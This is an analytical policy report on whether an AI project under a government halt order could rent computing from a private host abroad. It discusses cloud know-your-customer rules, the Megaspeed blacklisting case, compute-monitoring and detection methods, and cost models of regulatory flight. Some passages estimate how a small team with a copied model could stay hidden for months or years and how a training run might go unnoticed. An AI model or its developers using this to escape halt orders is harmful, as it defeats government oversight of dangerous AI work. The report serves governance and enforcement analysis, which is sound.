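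Egan and Heim suggest alerting the provider when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, by common estimates. At the 18-megawatt site with H100s, a training run would set off the first alert after about 22 days and cross the threshold after about 45, long before a run of 10²⁶ operations ended. The host would know even sooner, because the contract would state how many machines the customer wanted.

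The scheme does not cover running finished models. Even at peak speed, the 450 H100s that could run a thousand AI workers perform only about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations a year, so a project running its model on them could stay below the threshold for more than a year.

Heim and colleagues developed the idea further the following year. They compare computing providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. A provider could record who used how much computing, verify what customers said about their work, and enforce the rules by refusing service. Before a large training run, for example, it could demand proof that the developer had notified the government. It would also protect developers' models from theft.

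A provider can close an account, but it can't currently block a particular model unless it can see the customer's code or data. A halt order that relied on providers would therefore have to name the people and companies they must refuse, because providers couldn't check whether a customer was running the halted model.

Both papers deal mainly with the United States and acknowledge that customers could go elsewhere. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight of providers will be effective only if many countries adopt it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker rules, as a project looking for a private host would.

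### What the law requires in late 2026

In 2023, Egan and Heim wrote that American cloud providers had no obligation to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. No general rule requiring this has taken effect since. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021 to write such a rule for foreign customers, and President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreigners who trained powerful models. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule covering both.

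Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the rule would cover both bare-metal servers and ordinary cloud services. American providers and their resellers, including foreign ones, would have to investigate their customers and any foreigner who owned at least 25% of a customer. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal that March. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from a company that sells identity checks, still described it as unfinished in 2026. Providers will have a year to comply once Commerce publishes a final version.

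| Check | Status in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Verifying the identity of all foreign cloud customers | Proposed in 2024, apparently never finished |
| Looking for Chinese and other Country Group D:5 ownership | Required since November 19, 2026, as part of complying with the remote-access rule |
| Treating affiliates of blacklisted companies as blacklisted | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
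| Reporting suspected misuse to Commerce | Voluntary under a bill introduced in June 2026 |
| Identifying the owners of American AI customers | No general requirement |

The suspension appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The bill is the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). VOVE ID also reports that by January 2026 BIS had made customer checks a condition of export licenses for advanced chips. If so, a host that got its chips under such a license would have promised to check its customers, whatever its own country's law required.

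Only the search for Country Group D:5 ownership, among the checks in the table, clearly applies to a foreign host. An American project with no owners from those countries would pass it.

Rules elsewhere are patchy. Since 2022, India has required data centers and cloud providers to record customers' validated names, ownership and reasons for hiring the service, and to keep the records for five years. The European Union's AI Act places its main duties for large models on the developers, not on the data centers that rent them machines. It is unclear whether Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates or Paraguay requires records like India's.

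### What companies collect from customers

Heim and colleagues drew on the privacy policies of CoreWeave, Lambda, FluidStack, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, dated between 2022 and 2024. Taken together, large and small providers collect names, phone numbers, government identity documents, bank and tax details, and the internet addresses customers log in from. The list doesn't include a customer's owners or its reasons for renting the machines. A privacy policy also only tells customers what information a company may collect, without committing the company to check it.

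The bigger differences probably come from how each company does business. A listed neocloud like CoreWeave negotiates its largest contracts individually, and its lenders care who the customer is. Egan and Heim note that providers may already investigate large customers to make sure they can pay. But a customer that pays a year's rent in advance removes most of the reason for that check.

When a customer rents through a small reseller, the company that owns the machines may know only the reseller. For this reason, the proposed American rule would have required resellers to check their customers themselves, but it would not have covered a reseller with no American supplier.

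GPU marketplaces match machine owners with renters, often for a few hours at a time. FluidStack worked somewhat like this in 2022, when it rented out other companies' spare GPUs. A renter may need only a payment card and an email address to place a small order, and the machine's owner may learn nothing about them. But marketplaces rarely have thousands of GPUs on one fast network, so a project that wanted to train a large model would have to negotiate with a bigger company.

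### Privacy, cost and lost customers

Cloud customers trust providers with trade secrets, and many would object to a provider that inspected their work for the government. Egan and Heim try to avoid this objection by relying on invoices and ownership records, which providers can check without opening customers' files. The privacy objection is therefore stronger against monitoring what customers compute than against asking who they are. Microsoft took a similar position. It had publicly called for know-your-customer checks on AI computing, but in April 2024 it asked the Commerce Department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from the proposed rule (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

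Small providers worry more about cost. The i2Coalition, a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosts and clouds, objected to the same rule in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Banking gives them some reason for concern, since American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim argue, however, that a high threshold would affect only a few rich providers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

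That reply is weaker now that a small company with an 18-megawatt site can train a model the size of most Claude models of 2026. But even a thorough $100,000 investigation of one customer would add only about 0.05% to the $210 million price of a run of 10²⁶ operations. The proposed rule would have been a heavier burden because it covered every foreign account, however small.

Strict checks could also send customers to competitors in countries without them. Egan and Heim acknowledge this and recommend that the United States persuade other governments to adopt the same checks, and threaten to withhold chips if persuasion fails. Most lawful AI companies would probably answer a few questions about their owners rather than move to a less reliable host. The customers who left would include those with something to hide, so the checks would keep a fleeing project away from careful providers, but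 it could still find a careless one.

### When the owners are hidden

Banks have checked customers for decades, yet shell companies still hinder investigators. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American register of company owners would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting to it. A small GPU cloud has less experience checking customers than a bank does, and usually has no regulator supervising it.

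Enforcement matters as much as the rule. American regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. A permissive country that gained tax revenue from its data centers might be slow to penalize one for breaking the rule.

Even a host with accurate ownership records might not learn that its customer is under a halt order. Checks against sanctions lists and other blacklists find only people already listed, and a founder who has just received an order may not be on any. A host that searched the news for the founder's name would probably learn of the order within minutes.

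### Large orders stand out

Egan and Heim's best answer to these weaknesses is that few customers would need investigating. They expect most customers to fall far below the threshold or far above it. Companies that want thousands of linked GPUs have to reserve them in advance, usually through a sales team. A small host might get only one or two such orders a year, so it would have time to investigate each one.

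A host serving a run of 10²⁶ operations might never learn the project's real name, but it would know that it had an unusual customer. Somebody at the host would have to agree to give most of the site to an unknown company for seven months. The host's engineers would then deal regularly with the customer's engineers, and few people in the world have trained models on that scale.

A host would be less likely to know whom it was serving if the job were small. If the computing needed for a given level of ability really has fallen sixfold a year, a model as capable as GPT-4 would now take about 10²³ operations to train, costing around $210,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Running a thousand AI workers on 450 H100s would cost about $1 million a month. Those are ordinary sums for a GPU cloud, so a salesperson would have little reason to ask questions.

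A host might also prefer not to ask who its customer is. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. A host that wants to keep buying American chips therefore takes a risk if it serves an obviously strange customer without asking questions. A host that already has all the chips it needs and does no business in the United States has much less to lose, and might knowingly take the project on.

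## What happened to Megaspeed when the United States turned against it?

In November 2026, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that rented Nvidia GPUs to Chinese companies. Its case is the closest thing to a real test of how a private host fares under government pressure. No government had promised to protect Megaspeed, it kept machines in rented space in Malaysia, and American investigators had been looking into it since 2024.

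US officials suspect that Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and no charges against it had become public by late November. Nobody accuses it of hosting a halted AI project.

### The company and its customers

Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. According to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026), it changed its name and owner in March 2023, when Alice Huang became managing director. Most accounts treat that month as its founding. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved the renamed company within four days, which left little time to investigate its owners or plans.

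Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Liang cites an estimate that it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. That would buy about 115,000 GPUs at $40,000 per installed GPU, the price in the earlier loan example, though newer models cost more.

Megaspeed's customers used its machines remotely from China. This was generally lawful until the US remote-access rule of November 19, 2026, but shipping the chips to China without a license was illegal. Investigators have been looking for evidence of such shipments.

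Megaspeed's best-documented Chinese connection is with the technology company Alibaba. One of Alibaba's Singapore subsidiaries, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) refers to a report of $13.3 billion in chip deals linked to an Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed, though that figure may include chips that were never delivered. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips covered by US export restrictions.

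### Two separate investigations

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring of chip shipments turned up suspicious activity. It first gave a public account of the investigation on November 16, 2026, in a joint statement with the Justice Department. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) summarizes the departments' timeline.

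Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation in February 2025. They suspected several companies of making false declarations when buying servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere.

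For about four months, Singapore didn't know that the United States was also interested in Megaspeed. It found out on June 24, 2025, when BIS officers visited the company to check on the exported goods. Singapore police interviewed Alice Huang, by then chief executive, the same day and kept her passport.

The police also needed records from the countries the servers had come from and gone to. In July 2025, they asked US authorities for help getting information from Supermicro, the American server maker. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it repeated the request several times from September but has received only limited help. In February 2026, the police concluded that they didn't have enough evidence to show that Huang had committed any offense relating to the declarations. But they also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, so they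 warned her and barred her from returning.

The investigation into Megaspeed and six other people remains open. None of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

### Nvidia stops selling

The Commerce Department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June, probably because of that request.

The date Megaspeed's supply ended is less clear. The $4.6 billion estimate covers imports up to November 2025, five months after the decision. Evertiq cites earlier reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of chips over two years, and notes that US officials haven't said how much of this it bought before Nvidia stopped selling.

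After the June visit, the Justice Department took over with a criminal investigation. Accounts of the handover differ. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and told them that senior Commerce officials had agreed to this. 黃's *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026) reports that Commerce officials denied that any senior official had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused because Justice asked it to. In a joint statement, the two departments described the handover as the next step after the June visit.

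Whichever account is right, Commerce didn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List for another 17 months. In October 2025, Cheong and Lim (2025) described the company in *The Megaspeed Mystery* as the center of an investigation into Nvidia chips. They couldn't find its only listed director, Tan Yong Pong. A landlord or lender that searched for Megaspeed's name could have learned about the investigation a year before the blacklisting.

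One landlord, Bridge Data Centres, acted early. In February 2026, it removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings because of the US investigation, without waiting for a blacklisting or a court order. Bridge had strong reasons to worry about American opinion, because it belongs to Bain Capital, an American investment firm, and had borrowed from American banks. Those banks then tightened the wording of their loan documents to protect themselves if a tenant broke US law.

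Indonesian police also raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 at the United States' request. They reportedly found unused racks and no Nvidia GPUs, which could mean that the chips had gone elsewhere or that the data center had never opened.

### The scandal of November 2026

Alice Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025. On November 12, Singapore published its account of the case, and Megaspeed announced that an American law firm would count its GPUs and review its compliance with export controls.

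Malaysia's trade ministry responded on November 13, saying it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Officials had visited data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry said these visits were routine monitoring, not an endorsement.

Speedmatrix didn't need Malaysia's permission to bring in its servers because the country requires no permit to import AI chips. Since July 2025, though, companies have needed a permit to send high-performance US chips out again. The ministry and the customs service are now checking whether any of the chips left the country and whether the companies obeyed Malaysian law.

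Malaysia had allowed Megaspeed to do business there without promising it anything, so when the company became an embarrassment, officials could truthfully say they had never approved it. Malaysia and Singapore both said they don't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expect companies to take those controls into account.

The scandal made the delay a political problem in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went on television and blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay, and Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would force a decision within 30 days on whether to blacklist Megaspeed, according to Pereira in *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns*. BIS blacklisted the company on November 23, hours after Nvidia's board brought Jensen Huang back.

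### What the blacklisting did

BIS put seven companies on the Entity List: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four subsidiaries including Speedmatrix, and Alibaba's Apex. It cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced computing goods, in a rule quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS also stated that the companies were acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, the usual formula for a listing. It didn't state that any diversion had taken place, and it named no chips, sites or recipients.

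Suppliers now need a license to send these companies US-controlled goods, and BIS will normally refuse it. A committee from several departments made the decision, and the law lets the government add names without warning. A host can therefore lose legal access to these goods overnight, without a trial or a chance to reply first.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the listing has a gap because BIS left out a footnote it often uses to extend such bans to foreign-made goods containing US technology, such as most of Nvidia's chips. BIS rejects his reading and says sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now illegal, wherever the chip was made. Other US rules already cover such chips, so if McGuire is right, the gap probably matters more for ordinary foreign-made spare parts.

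Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, so the listing had little effect on the company's supply of new GPUs from Nvidia. It affected Megaspeed's other business partners more. BIS warns that "transactions of any nature" with a listed company carry a red flag, and Liang notes that such companies may struggle to get American spare parts.

On November 24, Malaysia's trade ministry said the country's investment agency would advise every data center operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). The advice was not an order, and Malaysia hadn't announced that anyone had broken its laws. But few operators would want to ignore advice from the government that licenses and connects data centers.

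### DayOne ends the lease

DayOne, the landlord with the two large sites in Johor, was renting 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that on November 24, the day after the listing, DayOne began telling its lenders it would formally end the contracts within 90 days. DayOne didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (*DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

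The listing doesn't by itself forbid anyone to rent floor space to Speedmatrix, since its license requirement covers goods, software and technology. DayOne had other reasons to leave, including a planned share sale in the United States worth billions of dollars, which it has put on hold. The sale could still happen in 2027, but Bloomberg's sources said DayOne would first have to remove every link to Megaspeed to win investors back.

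It is hard to say how much the listing alone contributed to the decision. Malaysia issued its advice the same day DayOne started calling its lenders. The remote-access rule was five days old, and its 90-day deadline was running. DayOne had kept Speedmatrix as a tenant for nine months after Bridge removed Megaspeed, so the investigation alone evidently hadn't been enough to end the tenancy.

### How long each step took

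The table gives the delays as closely as the public dates allow. Commerce hasn't said in which month of 2024 it opened its investigation.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce opens its investigation, 2024 | Nvidia stops selling, June 2025 | 5 to 18 months |
| Nvidia stops selling | Bridge removes Megaspeed, February 2026 | 7 to 9 months |
| Nvidia stops selling | Entity List filing, November 23, 2026 | About 17 months |
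| Entity List filing | DayOne starts telling lenders, November 24 | 1 day |
| Entity List filing | Last date for DayOne to end the lease, around late February 2027 | About 3 months |

Almost all the delay came before the listing. Governments, a chip vendor and one landlord had known of the suspicions for months or years, yet Megaspeed still had 18 megawatts in Johor. DayOne started leaving a day after the listing.

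### What went on running

There is no public report that anyone switched off or seized Speedmatrix's machines at DayOne when Nvidia stopped selling or when BIS listed the company. The building's landlord was the first to set an end date. This fits the earlier estimate that a cluster can run for a long time without its chip vendor.

But it isn't known how busy the machines were, how many had failed, or whether Megaspeed could still get repairs. Megaspeed may also have had trouble attracting customers after its name appeared in the press. The case shows that a host can keep its building for 17 months after losing Nvidia, but it is weaker evidence that a customer could have completed a large training run there.

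The DayOne site also has room for only a small part of the hardware Megaspeed bought. At the earlier estimate of $25 million to $38 million of machines per megawatt, $4.6 billion of hardware would need 120 to 185 megawatts, so the 18 megawatts at DayOne could hold 10% to 15% of it. Megaspeed had other landlords, so this doesn't prove that the rest went to China, but someone will have to account for it. The law firm's inventory should help if the firm has access to every site and Megaspeed publishes the result.

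Bloomberg reported on November 28 that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. That link wouldn't by itself show that the chips came from Megaspeed.

### What carries over to a fleeing project

The landlords' behavior is the part of the Megaspeed case that best applies to a fleeing project. Neither Bridge nor DayOne waited for a court, and neither seems to have needed proof of wrongdoing by its tenant. Each had more to lose in American financial markets than it could earn from one tenant. A fleeing project would have the same problem with any landlord that borrows from American banks or hopes to sell shares in New York. A local landlord without those ties might have kept Speedmatrix, at least until Malaysia issued its advice.

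A host government would probably also respond to a project evading a halt order as Malaysia did to Megaspeed, though this is less certain. Malaysian officials acted before finding any breach of Malaysian law because they didn't want the country to become known as a way around US export controls, and such a project could cause the same embarrassment. But Malaysia is negotiating over its own supply of chips, which gives Washington unusual influence there. A country with few data centers to protect might take longer to respond.

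The 17 months between Nvidia's decision and the listing are a poor guide to how long a fleeing project would have. Investigators suspected Megaspeed of moving chips, so they had to trace servers through several countries, and Singapore is still waiting for American help with that. To enforce a halt order, a government would only need to find out where the project was working. It would know the project's name, its staff and probably its backers from the first day. The Megaspeed case also involved two US departments, and by several accounts one was waiting for the other. When Commerce acted alone against Anthropic in June 2026, it got two models withdrawn within hours.

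A fleeing project would have the most time if nobody connected it with its host. Megaspeed was too large to go unnoticed. The largest buyer of Nvidia chips in a region will eventually attract an export control officer's attention, but a host that filled one 18-megawatt site and then stopped buying would be much less conspicuous.

Megaspeed's customers had advantages that few fleeing projects could match. Alibaba has the money to finance a host's purchases and the lawyers to fight a blacklisting, and it has promised to pursue every legal route. The Chinese government wants its companies to have computing power and can raise the matter in trade talks. These advantages had not saved the lease at DayOne by early December, so a project without a state's support could expect its landlord to be less patient. But the United States cared about Megaspeed mainly because of its connection with China,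 so officials would have one less reason to look into an American project with no Chinese customers or investors.

A fleeing project would be in a position more like that of Megaspeed's customers than Megaspeed's own. The customers own no chips in Johor, and under DayOne's timetable they have up to three months to copy their work to another host before the lease ends. Regulators could accept such a delay when their concern was future chip shipments, but a government that considered a training run dangerous would press for an immediate end. In 90 days, an 18-megawatt site full of B300s could complete almost two-thirds of a 10²⁶-operation run.

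## Which fleeing projects could a private host serve, and for how long?

A private host would be almost useless to some fleeing projects and quite useful to others, because the projects need very different amounts of computing power, money and time. The most developed argument that AI companies couldn't leave the United States is about the largest companies.

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a February 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop such a company from leaving and probably would. Taking controlled chips out of the country counts as exporting them, so the government could forbid it. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a leading company would need to move millions. The government could also freeze the company's money under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The company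 couldn't leave secretly, because it would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of staff. If it instead abandoned its American chips, money and models, it would fall behind its rivals unless it was already "extremely far ahead".

### Renting instead of moving

Export controls on moving chips do little against a project that rents chips already abroad. The government could stop the host from buying replacements, but a cluster can probably last through a training run without them. A frontier company, however, couldn't find the millions of chips it would need to rent in permissive countries.

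Freezing a project's money also makes it harder to rent computers, but how much harder depends on how much the project has to pay. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* thought that the need for American investors was enough to prove the title's claim, since American venture capital came to $340 billion in 2025, against $58 billion in Europe. Losing those investors would be a serious obstacle for a company like Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing in one quarter. But a single training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $210 million, less than 0.4% of the European total, and running a thousand AI workers costs about $1 million a month. Redwood Research concedes that the measures it describes probably wouldn't stop individuals from leaving with their private money.

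A dozen people could leave without attracting press coverage. A home state that had just ordered them to stop would soon notice they were gone, but it might not learn where their model was running. Redwood Research expects that a model taken abroad illegally would be discovered, because a highly capable model that appeared without a long training run would look suspicious. This argument applies well to a project that sells its model to the public, but outsiders would have much less to notice if the project used the model only for its own research.

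Another reader pointed out that researchers from American companies already work at Mistral, a French AI developer. The post's author agreed that staff can probably leave, but not with enough chips, money and intellectual property to keep a company's lead.

### If rivals have to stop too

Losing the lead matters most if rivals keep working, as they would if one government halted one company. Renting an 18-megawatt site full of H100s costs about $85 million a quarter, and Anthropic already spends more than a hundred times as much on computing. If its spending keeps growing fourfold a year, as Josh You estimates, the ratio will pass 400 within a year. A fleeing project could use better training methods, but Anthropic could use them too.

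A halt might instead cover everyone. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Under a general pause, the best lawful models would stay roughly as they were, so a fleeing project might match or pass them with a much smaller cluster than a frontier company's. A project that escaped with a copy of one would start level, and even slow progress would put it ahead. A project without a copy would have a fixed target. If the best lawful model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, an 18-megawatt site with B300s could match that in about 14 months using today's methods.

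It is harder to judge how much further the project could get. Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, but that gain came from a whole industry with huge clusters for experiments. A few dozen people at one site would probably progress much more slowly, unless AI workers could do most of the research. IFP reads the employees' letter as claiming that the leading companies are close to having such AI workers.

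The main reply is that a forbidden training run is easier to find when all other training has stopped. Suppose GPU clouds are running 200 large jobs, including one forbidden training run, and software can tell training from other work with 95% accuracy. If 49 of the other jobs are lawful training runs, the software flags about 55 jobs, and each has a 1.7% chance of being the forbidden one. If a general halt has stopped lawful training and the other 199 jobs are all different kinds of work, the software flags about 11 jobs, and the chance rises to nearly 9%. Inspectors could visit 11 sites fairly quickly. The job counts are invented, but some classifiers have reached 95% accuracy in tests. The method would also require hosts to share their measurements, which a host in a permissive country might refuse to do.

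Governments enforcing a general halt would also search harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether developers are obeying such limits, including a group aimed at covert projects. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that governments couldn't rule out hidden facilities with full confidence, even at that size. It reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them.

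A neocloud's chips are probably among the traceable ones, so a project that rents them hides only its own identity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many inspections it would take to find forbidden clusters inside other large users of electricity. It leaves out data centers and crypto mines because a treaty would already require their owners to declare them. Inspectors would therefore have a neocloud's building on their list, but a permissive country that hadn't signed the treaty might not let them in.

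*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each. A private host would have a harder time because it has no police or intelligence service to keep inspectors away.

The lone-violator reply is weaker for a project that only runs a finished model. Other companies would presumably still be allowed to run their own models, so the project's work would look much like theirs.

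### When flight pays

Moving an activity to escape a rule is called regulatory arbitrage. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes it as a game with three steps. A government regulates what companies do on its territory. The companies comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity abroad. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its rules beyond its borders.

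Evading regulation costs a business most when it depends on large, indivisible physical assets that the state can seize, and least when its product is digital. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where fair use protected it, and offered the resulting service in Europe without becoming liable there for the scanning. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether sales of new cryptocurrency tokens shifted to Europe after US regulators signaled tougher enforcement in July 2017. It describes a shift as plausible because relocation was potentially cheap, but allows for other explanations.

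An AI project makes a digital product but needs a large amount of computing hardware to do it. Renting that hardware gives the project less to lose by fleeing, because the host owns the property at risk.

Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. Congress passed the CLOUD Act about 20 months after a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. A company that plans to operate for decades has to allow for such a response, but a project that needs a host for four to eight months might finish first. It couldn't count on having that much time, because governments sometimes act within hours, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic.

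The model also assumes that a company moving abroad still wants to sell to customers in the country it left, so the government can threaten to close that market. This threat would have little effect on a project that used its AI as a private workforce.

Lancieri and colleagues give no formula, but their comparison is easy to write down for a project with one job to finish. Flight pays if

*pV* > *C* + *W*.

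Here *V* is what the finished work is worth to the project, and *p* is the chance of finishing before someone cuts the project off. *C* is the cost of leaving, including rent and any property lost at home, and *W* is what the project would gain by obeying. If the risk of being cut off is the same every day and a project runs for *m* days on average before that happens, its chance of finishing a job of *t* days is e^(−*t*/*m*). The two values of *m* in the table are only illustrations.

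| Run of 10²⁶ operations | Cut off after 90 days on average | Cut off after a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| 225 days, on 18 megawatts of H100s | 8% | 54% |
| 140 days, on 18 megawatts of B300s | 21% | 68% |
| 36 days, at a converted 100-megawatt mine | 67% | 91% |

A project that kept its latest checkpoint and found another host could continue, so its real chances would be somewhat better.

A company's threat to leave is credible only if it would still rather leave than obey once the government refuses to back down. For a frontier company, *p* is close to zero and *C* includes most of what it owns. *W* may also be large, because a halt on new training might let the company keep selling its existing models. Redwood Research concludes that these companies can't bargain by threatening to relocate.

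Threats to withdraw from a foreign market are easier to believe, because the company keeps its home business. Google and Meta left China, and Apple and Meta have withheld AI models from Europe.

OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will send AI development to places with little oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the case for weakening oversight to stay competitive. The warning is more plausible for companies that don't exist yet, since their founders can start abroad without abandoning anything. A small team might also benefit from leaving, but it would gain nothing by threatening to leave.

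It is unclear how readily AI companies would move. Heim and colleagues distinguish relocating a business from sending only its computing work abroad, and in 2024 they called for research into how far companies would go to avoid oversight.

### What the host would gain and lose

A host's willingness to take a fleeing project would depend mainly on its other customers. In the earlier loan example, a host with 10,000 GPUs clears $10.7 million a month when full and loses $6.0 million a month if the tenant using 80% of them leaves. Suppose a fleeing project offers to rent that 80% for a year at the ordinary price of $3 per GPU-hour. If the GPUs are H100s, a year is about long enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the main tenant has already left, accepting would improve the host's finances by $16.7 million a month, or about $200 million over the year. If the host is full, the offer adds nothing,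 because the host would have to remove a lawful customer to make room.

The full host also has more to lose. If it has an even chance of being discovered and losing two years of profits, or about $256 million, its expected loss is $128 million. To break even, it would have to charge the project about 60% more, or $4.80 an hour per GPU. A host losing money has no profits to protect unless it expects to find another tenant.

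Any host that wanted to grow would also risk its chip supply, credit and lease. A firm with few other customers, enough chips and no plans to expand might take the project anyway. Such firms should be rare while AI computing is scarce, though a few in Southeast Asia may soon lose their Chinese tenants, leaving them short of customers.

Some hosts might also compete for customers by asking them no questions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that customers may prefer the providers least able to monitor them. A host with that reputation could charge more, but it would also attract criminals and the investigators pursuing them.

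The project could also try to win over the government. Lancieri and colleagues point out that companies can share the gains from arbitrage with the country that takes them in. They cite Ireland, whose low taxes and light regulation drew technology companies that paid high salaries and increased exports. If a government agreed to protect the project in exchange for such gains, the project would have a state sponsor and would no longer depend on its host's willingness to take the risk.

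A host that accepted the project could later report it. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends whistleblower programs to help find hidden data centers. A reward large enough to persuade an engineer to come forward could also persuade the owner, especially if the project had paid its rent in advance, because the owner would then lose less income by reporting it.

### Four kinds of fleeing project

The computing and money columns below come mainly from published figures and earlier calculations. The last column is inference, because no halted project is known to have tried moving to a private host.

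| Project | Computing needed | Visibility | Money needed | Likely time before being cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An entire frontier company | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs or more | Obvious at once | Billions of dollars a quarter | Days, if it could start at all |
| A small team with a copy of a trained model | About 450 H100s for a thousand AI workers | Low | About $1 million a month | Months, possibly years |
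| A company that moved its computing before any order | Often tens of thousands of GPUs | High, because its sites are known | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Hours to about three months, longer with a host that has no US ties |
| A project fleeing a state with less reach than the US | Varies | Could be open | Varies, with ordinary banks available | Years if Washington stays out, otherwise as for an American project of its size |

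Redwood Research's conclusion still holds for an entire frontier company. The evidence is fairly strong that private hosts in permissive countries lack the capacity and that the United States has the legal powers to stop the move. That a president would use those powers is a prediction, though the order against Anthropic makes it more plausible. One LessWrong reader also doubted that any country is both rich enough to take in such a company and independent enough of the United States, China and the European Union to protect it.

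A small team doesn't need a country like that. Its 450 H100s would be less than 5% of the 10,000 that *How to Catch a GPU* says governments might miss. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that companies will find it easier to change countries as AI does more of their work, because AI labor can move between data centers. Headquarters, shareholders and the need to do business in large markets still make it hard for most companies to move, but a small fugitive team may have none of these constraints.

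The team could last for months or years, but this is a guess based on its small size and on how long hidden crypto miners and outlaw web hosts have survived. Investigators would probably find it through its people or payments rather than its machines.

The team also couldn't get very far by training new models. On 450 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than 17 years. If training methods became six times as efficient each year for two years, and the team could get them, the same result would then take about six months, but a general halt would slow that progress. The team could still use the model it already had. It could therefore defeat a halt order meant to stop dangerous uses of an existing model more easily than one meant to stop larger training runs.

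A company that had moved its computing abroad before any order would not need to search for a host. Its contracts would be in place, and its host's lenders would have accepted it as a customer. But moving is expensive and hard to do quietly. Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) describes a move by Langdock, a young company under no order to stop.

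The US government might also respond before the company had finished moving. On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no details and said he hadn't yet told his own officials. Redwood Research expects even a gradual departure to provoke a substantial backlash.

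How long this company lasted after an order would depend on who ran its machines. An American operator could cut it off within hours, but a locally owned host might keep serving it much longer. Three months' notice from a landlord, as in the DayOne case, would be long enough for a 36-day run at a 100-megawatt site. A company that moved only its headquarters would gain almost nothing, because the United States could still order American data centers to stop serving it.

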